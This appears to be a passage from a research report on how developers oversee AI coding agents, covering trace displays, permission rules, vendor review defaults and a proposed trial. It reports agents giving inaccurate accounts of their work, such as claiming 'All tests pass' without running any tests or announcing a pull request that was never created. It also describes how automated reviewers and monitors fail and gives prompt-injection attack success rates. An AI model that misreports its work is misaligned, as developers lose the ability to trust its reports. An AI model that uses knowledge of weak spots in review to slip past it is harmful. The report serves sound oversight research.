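*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a display can improve judgement. It tests Trace2Flow, a system that turns an agent's finished work into a diagram in which each step opens to show its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed agents' work on tasks such as screening job applications and sorting news articles. Their judgements of whether the agent had completed the task were correct in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram, compared with 7 of 23 without it.

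The diagram helped more with some types of error than others. One set of instructions had mixed up the destinations of two groups of articles, and the diagram showed each group going to the wrong place. Five of six reviewers caught this with the diagram, and one of six did without it. In another task, the agent had accepted a fictional location as European. The diagram raised the number who caught this mistake only from two of six to three of six, because the steps themselves looked normal. This difference between error types may be why Trace2Flow helped while the flowchart tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did poorly.

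Reviewers who compared several sources of evidence judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output were correct in 1 of 10. Careful people are more likely to compare sources, so comparing them may not account for the whole difference.

Every piece of work participants reviewed contained an error, which is a serious limitation. Someone who rejected everything would have scored perfectly, so the diagram could have made people more suspicious without making them better judges. But participants with the diagram also answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly, compared with 57% without it, so they probably understood the process better.

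Evidence of smaller gains in looking up information is easier to find. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' traces 38% faster with the paper's interface than with a standard dashboard. But they knew what to look for because they were given questions, while a developer reviewing real work has to suspect a problem first.

### Whether the agent's own summary is reliable

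Many developers read the report an agent writes when it finishes and never study the trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with automatic logs from 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

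A faithful summary can leave out routine details, such as every file the agent opened, but a developer needs to know if the agent deleted a folder. About 0.3% of the logged actions were of an irreversible kind, so an average across all actions does not show whether reports mention them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices an agent did not point out to the user, along with evidence the user can check.

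Some reports contained claims that the log could not support. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent announced a new pull request, but the log contained no command to create one. It is unclear how often this happens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge the claims that simple matching could not settle, but its judgments matched a human's on only 56% of a sample of 99, so they drew no conclusion from its estimate.

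When the agent had followed its plan, its report usually matched what it had done. The further it had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the log. This comparison is rough because it used only six broad types of action. Still, the pattern could undermine plan review, where developers object far more readily than at permission prompts. A developer who approves a plan and later reads a report that resembles it may wrongly conclude that the agent followed it.

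An incomplete report is also only a weak sign of a mistake. Reports left out just 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the code the agent wrote than in other sessions.

Summaries are therefore a convenient guide to the work but weak evidence that it is correct. The 12 agent users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had similar doubts and preferred records of observable actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that a display could mark any claimed result that no action in the log verifies. A warning that no test had run would give the developer a specific reason to doubt the summary, without making her read 59 actions.

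### Stating a preference and committing to it

Even a developer who judges well gains lasting protection only if she changes what the agent may do. In Yan's permission experiment, people who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than people who approved every action, mainly because they chose "ask" so often and then approved the requests that followed. The gap was about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It was 25 points before extra recruitment weakened the comparison, but the earlier sample included only 16 rule-writers.

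An "ask" rule lets the user decide case by case, while a "never" rule commits the user to refusing before the agent can make a particular request sound useful. "Never" rules stopped all 31 unwanted actions they covered. "Ask" rules sent 199 unwanted actions back to participants, who refused only 66 of them.

Objecting to an action in advance did not reliably stop people from approving it later. Some people had said that the agent should never take a certain action, but then set the relevant rule to "ask". When the agent later asked to take that action, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

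"Ask" could still be a sensible choice. A ban on spending would stop an unwanted lounge pass, but it would also stop the airport ride that the user had requested. In the experiment, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. For private data, a ban would have stopped only unwanted actions, but participants could not have known that when they set the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

Rule-writers approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. The reason is less clear, but rule-writers may have felt that their rules already protected them. The comparison is imperfect because they saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them for approval. All the groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control was as poor a guide to safety as confidence was in the studies of agents' errors.

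Yan proposes that before people choose an "ask" rule, they see examples of the prompts it would produce. After someone approves several similar requests, the system could also suggest a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one person while still asking about new recipients. The experiment did not test such suggestions.

Yan, Lei and colleagues built a system that turns users' corrections into "skills", instructions that the agent can apply to later tasks. Skills may prevent a repeated mistake, but they don't create a stronger control, because they guide the model without limiting what it can access.

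### Matching the display to the aim

How useful a display is also depends on when people see it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) draw on interviews with 17 experienced developers to distinguish four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. Most of the displays tested here support review, which may catch faulty code before anyone uses it but may come too late to stop a deletion.

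*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected how well they corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but with smaller gains, if any, in stopping those that occurred. Reviewing a plan may therefore work mainly by preventing mistakes.

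The most promising displays for helping people notice errors point to something specific, such as a failed test or a claim the log doesn't support. To judge the work correctly, people seem to need evidence beyond the agent's own account. A diagram can provide it when the error is in how the steps connect, but catching a wrong fact or a forgotten refund requires an independent check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Before reading the agent's explanation of why its code works, a developer could likewise write down a few cases the code must handle.

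There is much less evidence that any of these displays leads people to choose stronger controls. The studies of traces and diagrams measured how people judged finished work, and Yan's participants set their rules before they saw the agent act. A display meant to strengthen controls would probably need to offer a specific restriction alongside the incident that justifies it. Browser makers raised adherence by making the safe option prominent, and the same technique might lead a developer to block her agent's access to a credentials file it has just read. A randomised trial could test this by counting how many developers accept the restriction and still have it in place months later.

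## Oversight for developers who work on their own

A company can require its developers to keep their agents under control. OpenAI, for example, limits its staff to Codex modes that keep the agent in a sandbox. *Balancing speed and safety*, an Amazon Web Services guide for companies, recommends that a person approve most changes to shared code and that a second person review the most sensitive ones. For a developer who works alone, oversight depends on the agent's default settings, what the agent shows her and which settings she changes.

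### What the main agents offer in late 2026

Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, all offer a sandbox and automated review, but they differ in which of these is on from the start:

| Agent | Sandbox | Automated review | What happens to a doubtful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Optional | On from the start | The reviewer blocks it and the agent looks for another way |
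| Codex | On from the start | Optional | The reviewer blocks it and the agent must find a safer way or ask |
| GitHub Copilot | Available | Optional | The developer decides |
| Kiro | Optional | Optional, for paying users | The reviewer blocks unsafe actions and asks about unclear ones |

Codex relies mainly on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default the agent can write only in the current project and temporary folders, has no network access, and asks the developer before going beyond these limits. She can have a reviewing model answer those requests instead. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an option from August 2026 that lets her turn this on without editing a configuration file. The reviewing model checks only requests to go outside the sandbox, so it would not check a command that deletes unsaved work inside the project. In Claude Code,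 the reviewer does check most shell commands inside the project, but the sandbox is off until the developer turns it on.

According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's reviewer is a model that approves requests it classifies as clearly safe and sends the rest to the developer. It cannot refuse a request. The developer therefore sees fewer prompts, which may make her more attentive, but she still decides every doubtful case. Copilot's sandbox can restrict access to files, the network and credentials. A company can impose sandbox policies that its developers cannot weaken (GitHub, 2026), but a developer working alone writes her own policy and can abandon it.

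*Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) gives an idea of how many permission prompts a reviewer can remove. Kiro used to ask for permission before 158 of every 1,000 actions. In a week of internal use at Amazon, permission rules settled about 700 of every 1,000 actions. The reviewer handled the other 300, sending about six to the user and blocking fewer than three. The two samples cover different users, and some rules may also have produced prompts, but the reduction is probably still large.

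Claude Code and Codex both keep records on the developer's computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says Codex saves transcripts of its automated reviews by default, and suggests that users have Codex analyse them before changing permissions. Claude Code saves transcripts of whole sessions, and its reviewer blocks the agent's attempts to alter them, but a developer still has to find and read the files.

The agents also differ in how they show a blocked action. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* said that most notices in Claude Code gave only the type of tool and the words "Blocked by classifier". The list of blocked shell commands showed the agent's own description of each command, a kind of account that people tend to trust too readily. According to newer documentation from Anthropic, the notice names the rule that the action broke, such as the one against sending data outside,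 and the list shows the command itself. Kiro prints its reason beside the blocked command. Codex lists up to ten recent denials and lets the user approve one retry of an action, which the reviewer can still refuse.

### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic is the main example of a vendor that moved individual developers to automated review without requiring it. It introduced the feature in March 2026 as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to bypass mode. On 14 August, Anthropic made automated review the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, the company began extending it to most of its apps on those plans. In the latest version of Claude Code, automated review is the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

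Users see one notice of the change and can restore manual approval for a single session or permanently. Those who had saved a different starting mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to change. Anthropic also stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the reviewer's work, but Kiro charges users for each action it sends to review, which gives them a reason to leave the protection off.

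The remaining permission prompts for shell commands now include an option to switch to automated review. A developer who is tired of approving commands therefore sees a safer alternative to bypass mode, which she must enable when she starts the program. The layout of Chrome's redesigned warning similarly made the safe choice easy.

The new default mainly affects people who had never chosen a mode. Those who were approving prompts without reading them probably gain protection, but a few who read carefully may lose some. People who deliberately start in bypass mode stay there, and a quarter of interactive sessions started that way before the change, so the default may miss many of the people who take the greatest risks.

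Automated review changes one risky setting without asking the user. It suspends the broad allow-rules that nearly half of active command-line users had written. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Making automated review the default can therefore protect people who had weakened their controls but had not chosen bypass mode.

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Automated review resumes once the user approves the next prompt. This keeps a mistaken reviewer from stopping the work, but it leaves the most disputed actions to a person who may approve almost anything. The user might pay more attention to a prompt that appears only after several blocks, and Kiro makes this more likely by stating why it flagged the action. Codex stops the agent's turn after three consecutive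 denials, or ten among the last 50 reviews, which interrupts the work more but can't be dismissed with a click.

### Why the comparison of sessions is not a trial

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June seems to show that automated review prevents harm. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under automated review. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, such as deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

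But automated review was still optional in those months, so users chose which sessions to run under it. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies for Anthropic. One engineer uses automated review for most of his work but checks each action himself when the agent changes live infrastructure. Another switches to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him. Anthropic gives similar advice about high-stakes changes. If many people work this way, the agent has more chances to do serious damage in sessions with manual approval, so those sessions could have the higher percentage even if both methods worked equally well.

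The percentages are also hard to compare because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of those with manual approval. At 6.3%, 63 of the flagged sessions would contain serious harm. If sessions with automated review ran longer and the systems therefore flagged 3,000 of them, 72 would contain serious harm at 2.4%. Automated review would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged fewer sessions with automated review than with manual approval, the advantage of automated review would be larger than the percentages suggest.

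Grading errors could also bias the comparison in either direction. A model graded both how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. With manual approval, the user had often approved the harmful command. If the model sometimes counted this approval as a request, it missed some unrequested harm, and the true gap is wider than the measured one. The sessions also came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and these users may differ from the rest.

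Anthropic could have tested the effect by giving the new default to a random half of accounts in August, for example, and to the other half in September. It could then have compared all sessions from the two halves in the month between. Counting every account in its assigned half, whatever mode its owner chose, would have shown the effect of the default itself.

### Visibility, a protective default, or both

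A vendor could leave every control optional and show developers what their agents do, perhaps through a live display or a weekly report. This design works only if the first four premises all hold, from the developer's ignorance to a lasting change in her settings. The best evidence comes from other fields and includes the shower meters and the messages about app permissions. Evidence from agents is less encouraging, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands that prompts showed them.

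The most likely way for this design to fail is that people ignore the display or take a long record without accidents as proof of safety. Its advantage is that it can reach many developers, because an open-source agent can summarise its own log on their computers without an account or a paid service. The display can also reach people who have turned every protection off.

A protective default alone does not require users to learn anything. It works only if the control stops enough dangerous actions and few harmless ones, and if users keep it on. Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests that the first condition holds. Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In Codex, 5.8% of the attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with automated review, compared with 19.0% with full access. Full access also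 removes the sandbox, so automated review may not account for the whole difference.

None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running with automated review. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode was only 0.09%, so the models resisted nearly all attacks without review. Automated review probably matters more for models that are more vulnerable to attack.

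In early tests, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions its employees' agents attempted. There is less evidence on whether individual developers will keep automated review. Anthropic published its case for making review the default a week before the change, so its data cannot show how many users later opted out. Most people keep defaults that rarely get in their way, which is a reason to hope developers will keep this one.

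A vendor can also remove an option that makes it easy to avoid oversight. Codex once had an option called "full-auto" that ran the agent in its sandbox without prompts. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that many people used it in scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent automatically, and that OpenAI eventually removed it.

A protective default can fail without the user noticing, because a dangerous action that the control permits looks like any other. Some defaults are easier to bring to open-source agents than others. A sandbox runs on the developer's own computer and can be on from the start. Automated review needs a capable model, which someone has to pay for or have a computer that can run. The rules for Codex's reviewer are public, so maintainers of other agents could adapt them, but a weak model might apply them badly. Having the agent's own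 model review its actions is cheaper, but AWS warns that two sessions of one model can miss the same problems.

The third design combines a protective default with a report of what it blocked. Developers are protected even if they ignore the report, and reading it lets them correct the reviewer's mistakes or withdraw access that the agent keeps trying to misuse. The protection requires the same assumptions as the default alone, and premises 2 and 3 matter only for the report's additional benefit. The evidence for this design is indirect. Facebook's developers fixed faults far more often when the report reached them during code review, and an engineer quoted by Vorwerck said that a block "made sense and explained why".

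This design fails if the report makes people distrust a useful control. In Anthropic's early figures, its reviewer caught 83% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would block an average of 0.83 dangerous actions and about four harmless ones per 1,000, so only about one block in six would be justified. A developer who read every entry might conclude that the reviewer was usually wrong and turn it off. At one of the companies in Vorwerck's article, about 10% of sessions included a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure does not show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

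The report should therefore put the most serious blocks first. It should also include the riskiest actions that the reviewer allowed, because a list of blocks contains only dangers that the reviewer noticed. An open-source agent could produce this report wherever it can run the underlying control. The combined design has the strongest case of the three for most developers, because it does not depend on them reading anything. Visibility is still the main way to reach people in bypass mode, who have left the default.

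### False confidence in a hidden control

One objection to protective defaults is that people may rely too much on a control they do not understand. Anthropic warns that automated review "does not guarantee safety" and tells users to check sensitive operations themselves. A developer may still give her agent harder or riskier work because prompts have stopped appearing. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he runs three or four sessions at once and had left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

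The results from Anthropic's testers roughly indicate how much extra risk would cancel the benefit of automated review. The testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, and automated review let through 11%. At those rates, a developer's agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before she was worse off than with manual approval. If she caught 60% herself, the break-even point would be less than four times as many. False confidence is therefore a greater concern for careful developers than for those who approved everything.

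A hidden reviewer is also a problem because it relies on what the user has written, and a developer who does not know that a second model reads her requests has no reason to word them precisely. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

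She may also overestimate how long her instructions last. According to Anthropic, if she tells Claude Code not to publish her changes until she has looked at them, the reviewer will block any attempt to do so. But the reviewer reads this instruction from the conversation, so the protection can disappear when the program condenses a long session and drops the message. The protection lasts if she forbids the action with a rule in her settings, which applies even in bypass mode. Visibility helps her here to use a control she already has, even if it would not have persuaded her to adopt one.

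### What an activity log can reveal

A detailed log can put the developer's own work at risk because it may contain unpublished code, a client's confidential data or a password that a command printed. A freelancer who has promised confidentiality may have no right to send such a log to an agent's vendor. Claude Code's reviewer treats session transcripts as sensitive and blocks the agent from publishing material from them unless the user has named both the source and the destination.

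Automated review also shares information, since each check sends part of the conversation and the proposed action to a model. This reveals little more if the company running the reviewer already runs the agent's model. It matters much more to someone who uses a downloaded model to keep her code private, because an online reviewer would defeat that purpose. She could instead run a sandbox and generate a report on her own computer.

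A report can be useful without including the whole transcript. Claude Code has a setup tool that drafts a description of the developer's systems for the reviewer. The tool takes the names of commands, servers and storage locations from past sessions, but not her messages. It asks permission before reading her wider command history, from which it takes the first word of each command. A weekly report could similarly list each type of action, the folder and how often it happened. Folder and server names may still identify a client, so the program should create the report on her computer and let her delete it.

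### A trial of a weekly report

A vendor could test visibility by randomly assigning users to receive a weekly report of their agent's riskiest actions or no report. The main outcome would be the share of users who work in bypass mode after three months. Suppose that this is 25% without the report and that the vendor wants to be able to detect a fall to 20%. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

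*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that a report with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of such trials. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With these figures,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.16) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

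If the vendor expected to lose track of a fifth of the users, it would need to enrol about 1,360 per group. Smaller effects require many more users. The median improvement in the medical trials of audit and feedback was 2.7 percentage points, and detecting a fall of that size from 25% would take about 3,900 users per group. A large vendor could easily recruit that many, but an open-source project might not.

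The 25% is a placeholder, because Anthropic's figure counts sessions instead of users and dates from before the new default. The trial would need to define a bypass user, for example as someone who starts at least half of their sessions in bypass mode. It should leave out sessions in isolated environments, where bypass mode is appropriate. It should check for broad allow-rules, since a user who switches from bypass mode to manual approval but lets every command run without a prompt has gained almost nothing.

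Clicks on the report would be the wrong outcome to measure, because the control group has no report to click on and so provides no comparison. An alarming headline could also attract many clicks without changing anyone's settings, and a developer who turned on a sandbox after the first report might never open another.

Comparing people who open the report with those who don't would be misleading, as it is with a dashboard, because more cautious users may be more likely to open it. Suppose that 25% of developers work in bypass mode without the report. Once it is sent, 40% of recipients open it, and 10% of them work in bypass mode, compared with 35% of those who never open it. The overall rate is still 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 35% = 25%, so the report has not reduced it, even though the comparison makes the report look effective. The analysis must therefore count everyone assigned to receive the report,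 whether or not they open it.

Harm would be the most important outcome, but it is much harder to measure. If 0.2% of users suffered a serious accident in three months and the report halved that share, the trial would need about 23,500 users per group to detect the difference. A smaller trial can show whether reports lead people to adopt controls, and separate tests can show how much those controls protect them. The vendor would need to collect only each user's group and the settings her sessions use, not the reports.
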